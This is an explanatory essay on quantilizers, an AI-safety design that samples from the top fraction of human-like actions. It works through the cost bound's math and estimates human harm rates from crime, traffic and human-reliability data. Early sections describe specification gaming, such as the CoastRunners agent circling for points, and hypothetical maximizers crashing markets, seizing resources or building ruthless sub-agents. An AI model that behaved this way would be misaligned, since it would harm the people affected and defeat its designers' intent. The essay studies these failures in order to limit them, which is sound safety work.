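# Is ordinary human behavior safe enough to anchor a quantilizer's cost bound?

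## What is a quantilizer, and what does its cost bound promise?

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that pursues a stated goal, but not as hard as it could. It starts with a trusted source of actions, usually those a human might take in the same position. It ranks these actions by the goal and picks at random from a top fraction set by its designers, such as the best tenth or hundredth. A conventional optimizer would instead look for the single action that scores best. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, proposed the idea in 2015. Her paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", was published in *AI, Ethics, and Society*, a collection from a 2016 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

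A quantilizer differs from other designs in having a proven limit on the harm that its goal fails to count. On average, it causes at most a fixed multiple of the harm of this kind that the trusted source would have caused. The multiple is ten if it draws from the best tenth of the source's actions, and a hundred if it draws from the best hundredth. The theorem gives the multiple, but the amount being multiplied depends on how people behave. A guarantee of "at most ten times as harmful as a human" is therefore reassuring only if ordinary human behavior does little harm. That is an empirical question, and criminologists and accident investigators have more to offer on it than AI theorists do.

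### The problem of an imperfect goal

Researchers commonly model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer. Such an agent assigns a number to how good each outcome is, works out the average of that number for each action, and takes the action with the highest average. This is fine as long as the number covers everything people care about, which it seldom does. Taylor gives an example in the abstract that opens MIRI's *New paper*: an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and which has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The people who gave it the task did not want a crash, but they never wrote that down.

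A weak agent with this goal will trade more or less as people do, and the omission does no harm. A strong one can search vastly more strategies, and if wrecking the market serves the goal slightly better than anything else it finds, it will wreck the market. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects small, harmless cases of the same failure, in which an agent does very well on a measure but badly at what the measure's designer wanted. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners raised its score by steering in a tight circle to hit one boost, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures selected for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

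The general pattern is called Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks what people want in ordinary cases tends to stop tracking it once someone pushes the measure to extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, gives a reason to expect the worst forms of this failure from the strongest systems. A large and rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that act as strategies against the searcher, and a weak search rarely finds them. Tests on a weak system therefore give little assurance about a strong one.

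One response is to write a better goal. Taylor took the goal's imperfection as given and asked how to limit the damage.

### How a quantilizer chooses

The design needs a *base distribution* γ (gamma), which gives the probability that the trusted source would take each possible action. It also needs a *goal function* U, which scores each action. If an action's result is uncertain, U(a) is the average score over the possible results. The third input is a fraction q, greater than 0 and at most 1. The designers know that U is only a proxy for what people want. The harm from action a that U leaves out is its *hidden cost* c(a), which the theory assumes is never negative.

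A quantilizer sorts the actions from highest U to lowest, then goes down the list adding up their probabilities under γ until the total reaches q. If an action's full probability would take the total past q, only the part needed to reach q is kept. The quantilizer discards everything below that point and draws one action from the rest, in proportion to the probabilities it kept. Those probabilities add up to q, so each is multiplied by 1/q to make them add up to 1.

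A toy case makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose a human trader has four possible plans:

| Plan | U | Human probability γ (q = 1) | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow heavily and bet on one stock | 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Bet on one stock | 3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Trade on published news | 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold an index fund | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

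At q = 0.2, the quantilizer chooses only between the top two plans, which together had exactly a 20% chance of being chosen by the human, and each becomes five times as likely as it was for the human. At q = 0.1, it chooses the borrowing plan half the time and the single-stock bet the other half, because only part of the bet's original probability falls within the top 10%. At q = 0.05, it always chooses the borrowing plan, just as a maximizer would.

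At q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution exactly. As q approaches 0, it moves toward the highest-scoring action that the human had any chance of taking. The bound holds whether actions with the same score are ordered arbitrarily, as in Carey, or share the leftover probability in proportion to γ, as in the formula from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

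For moderate q, designers could roughly approximate a quantilizer by sampling. For q = 0.01, they could draw ten thousand candidate plans from the human distribution, score them all by U, and pick one at random from the best hundred. For q of one in a billion, this method would need billions of candidates, so they would want a more efficient search. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

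### Why human actions

The theorem holds for any base distribution γ. A uniform distribution over all possible strings of commands would satisfy it but be useless, since nearly all such strings do nothing and nobody has grounds to trust the rest. Human actions are a better base because people know a good deal about what humans do, and because a human in the agent's position would act on the unwritten rules that the goal leaves out. MIRI describes a quantilizer with this base as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer. Selecting for the goal favors results people want, sometimes reached in new ways, while sampling from γ keeps the agent near strategies that are safer and easier to predict.

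MIRI gives the example of a system with the task of curing cancer. One way to lower cancer rates is to raise the rate of some other fatal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. This plan might score very highly under a badly written goal. A human researcher would almost never attempt it, so its probability under γ is tiny, and a quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 1/q. The same reasoning applies to seizing money or computing power, which would help a strong maximizer achieve a great many goals.

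The bound also applies to delegation. Taylor's design is related to an older idea, the satisficer, an agent that accepts any action above some threshold. A standard objection is that a satisficer could meet its threshold by building a ruthless maximizer and handing it the job, and its design doesn't rule this out. A quantilizer would do this at most 1/q times as often as the humans whose behavior γ describes.

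γ does not rule out any action in these cases. If a human would attempt the cancer plan once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may attempt it once in ten million. Safety depends entirely on how rare the bad action is among humans and how small q is.

### The cost bound

Write Q(a) for the probability that a quantilizer takes action a. The procedure above either multiplies an action's human probability by 1/q, or cuts it to something less, or removes it. So for every action,

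Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

The expected hidden cost of the quantilizer is the sum over all actions of Q(a) × c(a). Since c(a) is never negative, replacing each Q(a) with the larger γ(a)/q can only raise the sum:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The last sum is the *human baseline cost*, the average hidden cost of an action drawn from the human distribution. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most the human baseline cost divided by q.

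The argument is short because it doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful, what kind of harm they do, or how that harm relates to U. One inequality covers every non-negative hidden cost, including those no one has thought of. *Embedded Agency* compares the situation to picking from a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten one. Someone who takes an apple at random is very probably safe without inspecting any, but someone who selects as hard as possible using a flawed test may end up choosing among only the bad ones.

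The bound limits the average cost over draws for one decision, or for one plan chosen as a whole. Long runs of separate decisions need separate treatment. The average cost can be lower than the bound, and equals it only when all the hidden cost comes from actions that the quantilizer keeps and whose probability it raises by the full factor the bound allows. If the harmful actions score badly on U, the quantilizer discards them and does less harm than the human would have.

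The proof also assumes that γ is the true distribution of human behavior. Carey points out that in practice a system has only samples of human behavior and an approximation trained on them, and errors in that approximation can break the guarantee. From here on, we assume the system has the true distribution, so any remaining danger comes from human behavior itself or from how the quantilizer selects from it.

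### Why no other strategy does better

Suppose designers know only that the hidden cost averages at most k under γ, and they want the highest expected U they can get while guaranteeing that the expected hidden cost stays within a fixed limit. Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best strategy for this problem.

If a strategy S assigns probability S(a) to each action a, its worst-case expected cost is k times the largest ratio S(a)/γ(a). Suppose an adversary can choose any hidden cost function whose average under the human distribution γ is k. The adversary can put all the cost on the action with the largest ratio, giving it a cost of k/γ(a). The human average is then exactly k, and the expected cost under S is k times that ratio. No other allowed cost function gives S a higher expected cost, by the same reasoning that proved the bound.

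A designer who wants a cost ceiling of k/q must therefore keep every action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. A q-quantilizer gets the most U within those limits by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next, and so on until the probability runs out. Carey states the result in terms of overall performance, U minus hidden cost. The quantilizer guarantees at least its expected U minus k/q, and, for a suitable q, no other strategy has a higher guarantee.

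The quantilizer's optimality shows in a comparison with a familiar method, in which an agent draws ten human plans and carries out the one with the highest U. A given plan is at most ten times as likely to turn up among ten draws as in one, so this method has the same ceiling as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. But its choice lands on average about 9 percent of the way down the human ranking, while the quantilizer's lands 5 percent of the way down. The best-of-ten method does worse because it reaches the tenfold limit only for the very top plans and stays below it for all others.

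The theorem describes the best response when the designers know only the average and almost nothing about where the harm lies. Designers who know more can do better. If they had evidence that the very highest-scoring trading plans were mostly frauds, they would remove those plans from the ranking before drawing, and the theorem gives no reason not to.

### Why a single best action carries no such guarantee

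The simplest alternative, a maximizer, is vulnerable to the adversary because it puts probability 1 on one action. If a human would take that action once in a billion tries, the maximizer makes it a billion times more likely, and its hidden cost may be a billion times the human baseline. If a human would never take the action, there is no ceiling, because the adversary can give it any cost without changing the human average. Carey notes that the same holds when actions vary continuously, as with the exact angle of a steering wheel. Each exact action then has human probability zero, so any strategy that settles on one has no bound.

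A natural repair is to have the agent maximize U minus a penalty that grows as an action becomes less likely under γ. Unlike a quantilizer, this agent still settles on one action. Suppose a human chooses among a million plans, all equally likely. The penalty is then the same for every plan, so the agent takes the plan with the highest U and makes it a million times as likely as it was. Every plan is ordinary, but the hidden cost can still reach a million times the baseline, because the one plan that does terrible harm may also be the one with the highest U. A quantilizer's protection comes from the random draw at least as much as from the preference for human-like actions. Carey observes that the published methods for combining imitation with optimization, as of 2019, were variations on such weighted sums, and that they could incur arbitrarily severe losses when the reward function had errors.

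Penalizing a whole probability distribution, rather than a single action, is more similar to quantilization. Developers who fine-tune language models on human feedback often penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. This penalty does produce random behavior, but the divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when one action becomes enormously more likely. Suppose a strategy raises an action's probability from the human level of one in a trillion to one in a hundred and shrinks everything else slightly. The divergence is about 0.22 (in natural-logarithm units). A quantilizer with q = 0.8 has about the same divergence but can multiply hidden cost by at most 1.25, whereas the other strategy can multiply it by ten billion.

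### Three plans in a million

Suppose that of every million plans a human might carry out for some task, three are disastrous in a way that U fails to count, and the rest have no hidden cost. Let the hidden cost be 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, so that expected hidden cost is simply the chance of disaster. The human baseline cost is 3 in a million. The bound then runs as follows:

| q | Plans left to draw from, per million | Ceiling on the chance of disaster |
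|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 3 in a million | 3 | 1 |

In the worst case for each row, the three disastrous plans rank at the very top. At q = 0.1, they are in a pool of 100,000, so the chance of drawing one is 3 in 100,000. At q = 0.01, the pool shrinks to 10,000 and the chance rises to 3 in 10,000. At q = 3 in a million, the pool contains only those three plans, so disaster is certain in this worst case. The theorem still holds, but it only limits the probability of disaster to at most 1, which is true of any probability.

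How acceptable the risks in the middle rows are depends on the stakes. A 3 in 10,000 risk of a botched advertising campaign is excellent, but the same risk of an engineered epidemic would be appalling.

### A relative guarantee

All the figures in that table are calculated from the 3 in a million at the top, which does not come from the theorem. If it were 3 in a thousand, the proof would still hold, but the upper bound on the chance of disaster would be 3 in 100 at q = 0.1 and 3 in 10 at q = 0.01. If it were 3 in a hundred, the bound at q = 0.01 would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. A designer who wants the chance of disaster below one in a million at q = 0.01 needs humans whose own chance is below one in a hundred million.

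The bound depends heavily on the base distribution γ, and MIRI's summary lists this among the design's limits. Carey's formal version includes the dependence in its premises. Human demonstrations count as "k-adequate" when their average hidden loss is at most k, and the quantilizer's guarantee subtracts k/q from its expected U. The rationale is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions, but must then get those things right when demonstrating the task. This is a requirement on the teacher, and only evidence about how people behave can settle how small a k they meet.

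## Whose behavior, and which harms, does the bound count?

A designer might take the base distribution γ of human behavior from one trusted person, from careful professionals doing one kind of task, from the whole adult population, or from anyone in any mood. The theorem holds for all four, but the human baseline cost may differ enormously among them. That cost also depends on the goal function U, because the bound counts only the harm that U leaves out. The designer therefore has to specify whose behavior and which goal function before the human baseline cost has a definite value.

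### A few dangerous people set a floor

Suppose γ comes from picking a person at random from some group and taking whatever that person would do. The group's baseline cost is then the average of its members' baselines. Let a share m of the members do harm at rate r per decision, let the others do harm at rate s, and let each harm have a cost of 1. Then

baseline = m × r + (1 − m) × s ≥ m × r.

The baseline can't fall below m × r, however careful the others are, because s can't fall below zero. Suppose one person in a hundred does serious harm in one decision in a thousand, and the other ninety-nine do so in one decision in a million. The baseline is then about 11 in a million. The one dangerous person accounts for 10 of those 11, so making the other ninety-nine harmless would only lower the baseline to 10 in a million.

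A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then has a ceiling of about 1.1 in a thousand, which is roughly the rate at which the dangerous person does harm. The two roughly match because the theorem can't exclude the case where that person's actions all score higher on U than anyone else's. Those actions would then exactly fill the top hundredth of γ, and the quantilizer would imitate the dangerous person. For q smaller than m, the ceiling is higher because the quantilizer might draw only from that person's worst actions.

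Using a single person as the base is safer than using the whole group only if the designer knows something about that person. Someone picked at random from the group is dangerous with probability m, so the expected baseline is still 11 in a million.

### How unevenly people commit violence

A few people cause a great deal of harm, at least where criminologists can count it. In *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) studied 2,393,765 people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. They used personal identification numbers to link the national crime register to other official records, and counted each person's convictions for violent crime from 1973 to 2004, starting at age 15, the age of criminal responsibility. Violent crime included homicide, assault, robbery, arson and threats, but not sexual offenses.

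| Violent convictions | People | Share of population | Share of convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300,123 | 96.1% | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 69,300 | 2.9% | 36.8% |
| 3 to 10 | 21,530 | 0.9% | 43.4% |
| 11 or more | 2,812 | 0.1% | 19.8% |

People with three or more convictions made up 1.0 percent of the population and had 63.2 percent of the convictions. In the formula, m is about 0.01 and r is about six convictions per person over the period, so m × r is 62 convictions per thousand people, compared with 98 per thousand for the whole population. Even if everyone else had no convictions, this persistent 1 percent would keep the baseline at nearly two-thirds of its actual level.

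The other 99 percent still had 36 convictions per thousand people. Excluding the persistent offenders from the base distribution would make the baseline about 2.7 times lower on this measure. That reduction is useful, but small compared with the factor of 10 or 100 by which a quantilizer may multiply the harm.

These figures count convictions rather than violent acts, and police may be quicker to catch people they already know, which would make violence look more concentrated than it is. The study also left out first-generation immigrants, whose records were incomplete. Falk and colleagues warn that the skew could be less extreme in societies with more violence. Because the counts cover years of each person's life, they show how unevenly people commit violence but not how dangerous any one decision is.

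Crime is concentrated among a few people outside Sweden too. In *Ravenous wolves revisited*, Martinez, Lee and colleagues (2017) found 73 studies of how crime is distributed among offenders and pooled the 15 that had complete enough data on populations including non-offenders. The most criminally active 10 percent accounted for about 66 percent of crime, and the most active 5 percent for about half. The top tenth's share was 63 percent in the United States and 68 percent elsewhere. These figures cover crime of all kinds. The pooled population data included no self-reports, however, so we can't tell from them how much of the skew comes from who gets caught.

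### Professionals, good people and bad moods

Figures on violence are much less relevant to professionals doing one task. When a pharmacist decides whether to fill a prescription, the harms that matter come from misread labels and skipped checks. People with no criminal record make these errors too, and the errors may be spread more evenly across people than violence is. So a group whose behavior is a safe base for one decision may be a poor base for another.

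Designers would presumably most like a base of good people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, considers how to get one from a language model trained on human writing. The designer would give the model the opening of a text in which a good person describes how they intend to do the task, and let the model continue it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that the result might come from someone who isn't so good but thinks they are. Even a perfect model would have this problem, since some dangerous people think well of themselves.

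Asking for a good and extremely capable person changes the group again. The essay gives the example of a biologist whose very useful invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. More capable people can do more harm by accident, even when they mean well, so a group of experts may have a higher baseline cost than a group of ordinary people, even if the experts make fewer mistakes.

The mixture formula also works within one person, with m as the share of time they spend in a dangerous state. Someone who is reckless for one hour in a thousand has a baseline of at least a thousandth of their reckless rate, however careful they are otherwise. The Swedish data are weak evidence that such states matter. About 60 percent of the people with eleven or more violent convictions had a hospital diagnosis of a substance use disorder, against 1.6 percent of a matched comparison group without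 violent convictions, but Falk and colleagues couldn't establish whether the disorder or the violence came first. A designer who wants only the behavior of a trusted person who is sober and rested needs a γ that covers only those hours.

### Does one person offer enough to choose from?

A quantilizer may have almost nothing to select from if its base is one trusted person in good conditions, even though that base looks the safest. A reader raised this objection with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarized Taylor's proposal. The reader argued that a system that predicts a person very well will predict one specific action with near certainty, while a 'spread' of actions from a poor predictor reflects its errors more than the person. A system with the true human distribution would avoid those errors but would still put nearly all its probability on one action.

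Suppose a person takes action X with probability 99.999 percent, and all their other actions share the remaining 0.001 percent. Even if those other actions all score better than X, they fill only a thousandth of the top 1 percent of γ. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore takes X 99.9 percent of the time, so it barely differs from imitation. For the quantilizer to avoid X, q would have to be about one in 100,000. It would then be choosing among the rarest things this person does, which plausibly include slips and outbursts as well as insights, and its ceiling on harm would be 100,000 times the baseline.

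The reader considered having the person act unpredictably on purpose, but didn't see how the person could do that. Shah said he had no great answer, but suggested varying the starting conditions instead. People pass over many plans because they never thought of them, not because they judged them bad. A system could predict what the person would do if the options came in a different order, the room were slightly warmer, or they had just thought of a random word. The actions predicted across all these conditions would form the base distribution. Shah accepted that this can go wrong, since changing the temperature leads to worse decisions about whether to wear a jacket. He thought it could work in most cases, especially with different variations for different domains.

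This restores some spread, but it weakens the evidence that the person is safe. A person's good record covers only the conditions they have actually met. Small variations stay close to that record but may not change the person's choice much. Large ones give the quantilizer more to choose from, but they include conditions in which nobody has seen the person act. The mixture formula then applies again, with m as the share of starting conditions that bring out harmful behavior.

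The objection may also overstate how predictable people are. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, investigated whether human behavior is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in starting conditions grow into large ones later. The answer was less clear than the group had hoped, but chaos seemed at least possible on all or almost all relevant scales. If people are chaotic, even an excellent predictor with slightly imperfect measurements would be left with a range of actions a person might take. That range would probably be wider for a plan that takes a month than for a choice that takes a second.

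### Harm that the goal already counts

Only the part of people's harm that the utility function U doesn't penalize, the hidden cost, goes into the bound. Suppose the task is delivering parcels, and U is the number of parcels delivered minus a penalty for each collision. If the penalty matches the harm a collision does, collisions add nothing to the hidden cost, however often human drivers have them. If the penalty is 20 and the harm is 100, each collision adds 80. Noise that wakes the neighbors doesn't appear in U, so all of its harm is hidden cost.

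In the quantilizer's guarantee of expected U minus k/q, collisions that U penalizes correctly affect only expected U and aren't multiplied by 1/q. They may still become more common than among human drivers. But a quantilizer's expected U is never below the human average, so any extra collisions must come with enough extra parcels delivered to offset their penalty in U. Human accident and crime rates therefore overstate the hidden cost to the extent that U already penalizes those harms. Designers can lower the hidden cost by writing a better goal, without changing anyone's behavior.

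Carey's requirement that demonstrations be k-adequate means that the goal must account for the mistakes teachers often make themselves. For example, a driver who habitually speeds through residential streets must mention speed in the goal, while one who never speeds can safely omit it. Since the condition concerns an average, severity counts as much as frequency: a mistake that costs 1 and happens once in a hundred decisions weighs the same as a disaster that costs 10,000 and happens once in a million.

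Real teachers would probably meet this condition for harms that strong norms forbid. People rarely think to write "don't run people over" into a delivery plan, but they also rarely run anyone over deliberately. The condition is probably most likely to fail for harms that a whole profession or society takes for granted, because people who don't notice a harm are likely both to cause it and to forget to penalize it. Someone who never thinks about exhaust fumes, for example, will neither avoid them nor penalize them.

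It is also harder to meet when γ covers many people, because the designer has to anticipate other people's mistakes as well as their own. A designer who would never threaten a customer may not think to penalize threats, but some adults do make them.

### Good that the goal leaves out

The cost bound assumes that everything U misses is harm, but people also do good that nobody writes down. A laboratory technician whose stated goal is to process samples may also report near misses and help new colleagues. A quantilizer that selects for samples processed might drop both habits, which would make things worse even if no action in the top q does direct damage.

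Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about hidden effects. In each case the designers know only that hidden harm minus hidden benefit averages at most k under γ.

| Possible hidden effects of an action | Best guarantee comes from | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, no benefit | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's expected U − k/q |
| Unlimited harm, benefit up to b | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's expected U − k/q − (1/q − 1)b |
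| Harm up to L, unlimited benefit | Maximizing or imitating, whichever is better | Highest U − L, or human average U − k |
| Unlimited harm and benefit | Imitating | Human average U − k |

The extra loss in the second row follows from applying the ordinary theorem to each action's shortfall, which is how far its hidden effect falls below the best possible one, b. The shortfall is never negative and averages at most k + b under γ, so the quantilizer's average shortfall is at most (k + b)/q. Subtracting b bounds the average hidden loss at (k + b)/q − b, which equals k/q + (1/q − 1)b. At q = 0.01, b is multiplied by 99. If k is 0.001 and b is 0.01, the bound is 1.09, compared with 0.1 if b were 0, so even small overlooked benefits can account for most of it.

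When harm has a limit but benefit doesn't, quantilizing is never the best choice. In the worst case, all the hidden benefits lie in the actions the quantilizer discards, and every action it keeps does the maximum harm L. It then loses as much as a maximizer would and scores lower on U.

When neither hidden harms nor hidden benefits have a limit, any departure from imitation removes the guarantee. Suppose a human chooses equally often between plan A, with a hidden harm of one million, and plan B, with a hidden benefit of one million, so the average hidden effect is zero. If U ranks A first, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes A and loses a million. An agent that took A only 51 percent of the time would still lose 20,000 on average. The million could be any number, so neither agent's losses have a limit.

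The guarantee allows a single action to have any hidden cost, as long as the human average is finite, but it does require a cap on hidden benefits. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reversed this requirement, writing that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden cost has an upper limit. Unlimited costs do make the human average hard to estimate, but that is a separate problem.

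Carey also ran a small test on three simulated tasks, using recorded human play as the base. In Video Pinball, the hidden effect was purely a cost, a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to run up the score. In Mountain Car, where a car has to get out of a valley, and Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, the hidden effects could help or hurt without limit. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents on true performance in all three tasks. Compared with imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and in Video Pinball, the only task where the theorem applied. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst case and assumes the true human distribution, while these agents learned from a limited number of recorded games.

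Most real tasks seem to belong in the last row of the table, at least if one counts every distant effect of an action. On a strict reading, imitation would then be the only option with a guarantee. Shah was not very worried about this. He expected people to notice when a benefit disappeared, turn the quantilizer off and add the benefit to U. They couldn't recover benefits they had never known about, but he found that acceptable. His answer seems right for the technician's help to new colleagues, which people would soon miss, but less convincing for near-miss reports, whose absence might go unnoticed until an accident.

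The worst case is also a demanding standard, since it assumes that the hidden benefits come only from actions the quantilizer discards. If these benefits are unrelated to U, the top tenth of actions provides as much of them on average as the rest. The losses should be largest where increasing U reduces these benefits, as when every hour a technician spends writing reports is an hour not spent on samples.

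## How often do ordinary people do serious harm?

Calculating the guarantee of expected U minus k/q requires a value for k, the average hidden harm of a human decision. Nobody has measured k for human behavior as a whole, but public agencies count some of the harms it includes, such as killings and road deaths, and engineers have estimated how often skilled workers make errors. Multiplying those rates by 10, 100 and 1,000 gives a rough idea of how much harm the bound would allow at q = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

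Most of the counts are per year, while the bound applies to one decision. The conversion is a division:

rate per decision = rate per person per year ÷ decisions per person per year.

We'll guess that a person makes 100 decisions a day that could affect somebody else, or 36,500 a year. With 10 a day, every rate per decision would be ten times higher, and with 1,000 a day it would be ten times lower. We'll count each harm as 1, as we did for the three disastrous plans in a million, and assume a goal that includes nothing about harm to others.

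### Killing and lesser violence

The world had 5.1 homicide victims per 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The estimate comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which builds regional and global figures from the national counts that governments submit (*Intentional Homicide*, 2026). Deaths in armed conflict are counted separately and included at least 48,011 civilians in 2024.

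We can estimate the number of killers from the number of victims by assuming one killer per victim. Some killings have several killers and some killers have several victims, but these errors partly cancel. The rate is then 5.1 per 100,000 person-years. Dividing by 36,500 decisions per person-year gives about 1.4 killings per billion decisions. At q = 0.01, the ceiling is 1.4 in ten million.

The rate varies a lot by region. The UN Statistics Division reports 0.9 victims per 100,000 people in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean, a factor of about 21. That is 0.25 to 5.3 victims per billion decisions. The guess about decisions per day could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so it affects the result about as much as the choice of region.

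Much of this violence also comes from situations that an agent's task would rarely involve. Partners or relatives killed almost 60 percent of the women who died by homicide in 2024 and 11 percent of the men. Since men were 80 percent of all victims, these killings were about a fifth of all homicides. Organized crime accounts for part of the rest, especially in Latin America. A person planning a delivery route is probably much less likely to kill someone while doing so than the population average suggests.

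Homicide is only the most severe kind of violence. The Swedish records discussed earlier had 98 violent convictions per thousand people, including convictions for threats. The study counted convictions from each person's fifteenth birthday, over a period of 9 to 31 years that averaged about 20. That makes 4.9 convictions per thousand person-years, almost a hundred times the world's homicide rate, and about 0.13 per million decisions. The true rate of violence is higher, since many violent acts never lead to a conviction.

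### Deaths on the road

For driving, we have data on both the amount of activity and the harm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, the second-lowest rate on record (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). Deaths continued to fall in early 2026, with an estimated 7,770 from January to March, 4.3 percent fewer than a year earlier (NHTSA, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*).

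If we treat a 10-mile trip as one decision, the chance that it leads to a death is about one in nine million. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year makes 1,200 such trips. If we assign each death to one vehicle, their vehicle has about a 13 in 100,000 chance of being assigned a death that year.

The rate here also depends on the unit. If a driver makes ten decisions per mile about braking, steering and speed, the rate per decision falls to 1.1 per billion, close to the figure for homicide, but the danger per mile stays the same.

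The rate is also an imperfect measure of the harm drivers do to others, because it counts crashes that no driver could have avoided and drivers who died through their own mistakes, but leaves out everyone who survived with serious injuries.

At q = 0.01 the ceiling is one death per 91,000 trips. For our driver with 1,200 trips a year, that is a 1.3 percent chance of a death each year. Even at the mild setting of q = 0.1, about 366,000 people would die on United States roads each year if every trip were at the ceiling.

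Choosing safer drivers as the base would help somewhat. State rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Using Rhode Island drivers instead of drivers nationwide would reduce the baseline death rate by a factor of 2.3, assuming the difference comes from the drivers and not from the roads, speeds or distance to a hospital.

### Slips in skilled work

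When people do harm at work, it is usually by mistake. Reliability engineers describe such mistakes with the human error probability, which *Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)* defines as the chance that an error occurs when someone performs a given task. The best-known tables of these probabilities belong to the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

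A simpler method, SPAR-H, shows how the estimates work. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the Commission, reproduce its worksheets. An analyst starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action, then multiplies by factors for the conditions. For a diagnosis, barely adequate time multiplies the probability by 10, extreme stress by 5 and a highly complex situation by another 5. Together these make 250, which would turn 0.01 into an impossible probability of 2.5. When three or more conditions are unfavorable, the worksheet therefore uses a correction:

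error probability = (0.01 × 250) / (0.01 × 249 + 1) ≈ 0.72.

A skilled operator who gets one diagnosis in a hundred wrong on an ordinary day may get most of them wrong in an emergency. A quantilizer's base distribution therefore has to match the conditions in which the agent will work, because a low error rate on ordinary days is little evidence about γ in an emergency.

Another method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), sorts tasks into generic types and gives each a starting error probability. This is 0.55 for the least favorable type, 0.0004 for a routine task that a trained and experienced person performs several times an hour, and 0.00002, the lowest, for responding to a system command with the help of an automated supervisory system. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) checked the method's multipliers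 for error-producing conditions against later research. They assessed about 25,000 papers, found 180 with usable error data, and kept 32 of the 38 original conditions unchanged.

Their figures help with the earlier question of whether to use only a person's good hours. An unfamiliar task makes errors up to about 17 times as likely, and time pressure about 11 times. Fatigue matters much less in this method. Each 24 hours without sleep multiplies the error rate by 1.2. Errors are about 2.4 times as likely around 3 a.m., the worst time of day, as around 4 p.m., the best. So a designer gains far more by choosing someone who knows the task than by insisting that they are rested. Even the gain from familiarity is smaller than the hundredfold multiplication at q = 0.01.

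These numbers are rough. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, of the Commission's own staff, write in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* that many conventional methods lack a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions. In a review of methods for use in spaceflight, NASA warned that those offering numerical estimates came from nuclear power and should be used with caution elsewhere. It seems reasonable to trust the order of magnitude for a control room, but perhaps not for a law office.

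### From slips to injuries

The probability of an error is much higher than the probability of harm. Kelly and Boring point out that people make errors constantly, but most have no consequences, and the person, a colleague or a safety system often catches the others in time. Two radiation treatments in their course materials show how much can depend on catching an error in time.

In November 1991, a physicist preparing to treat a man with nasal cancer picked up another patient's chart and programmed the machine from it. He and a physician checked the machine's printout against the same wrong chart, so the two matched. Then an observer happened to ask how long the treatment would take. The physician said about 90 seconds and the physicist said more than 400, and the physicist went back to the chart and found the mistake. The patient's lips received an unintended dose, but he had shown no ill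 effects by the time of the investigation.

A year later, clinic staff failed to notice that a radioactive source had stayed inside an 82-year-old woman after her treatment. An alarm in the room flashed red, but the three technologists and the physician who knew about it thought the monitor was faulty. They reset it and sent her back to her nursing home without using the portable radiation meter. The source stayed in her body for almost four days. She died the day after it came out, and the Commission's medical consultant judged that the radiation had probably contributed to her death.

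Four people might seem to offer four chances to catch an error. They offered far fewer here because all four held the same mistaken belief. SPAR-H has a rule for this. Suppose that one person makes an error with probability 0.001 and a second person, who checks the work, would fail with the same probability if the two failures were independent. The chance that both fail depends on how closely the failures are linked:

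| Link between the two failures | Chance that the second person fails too | Chance that both fail, per million actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 |
| Low | 5.1% | 51 |
| Moderate | 14.4% | 144 |
| High | 50% | 500 |
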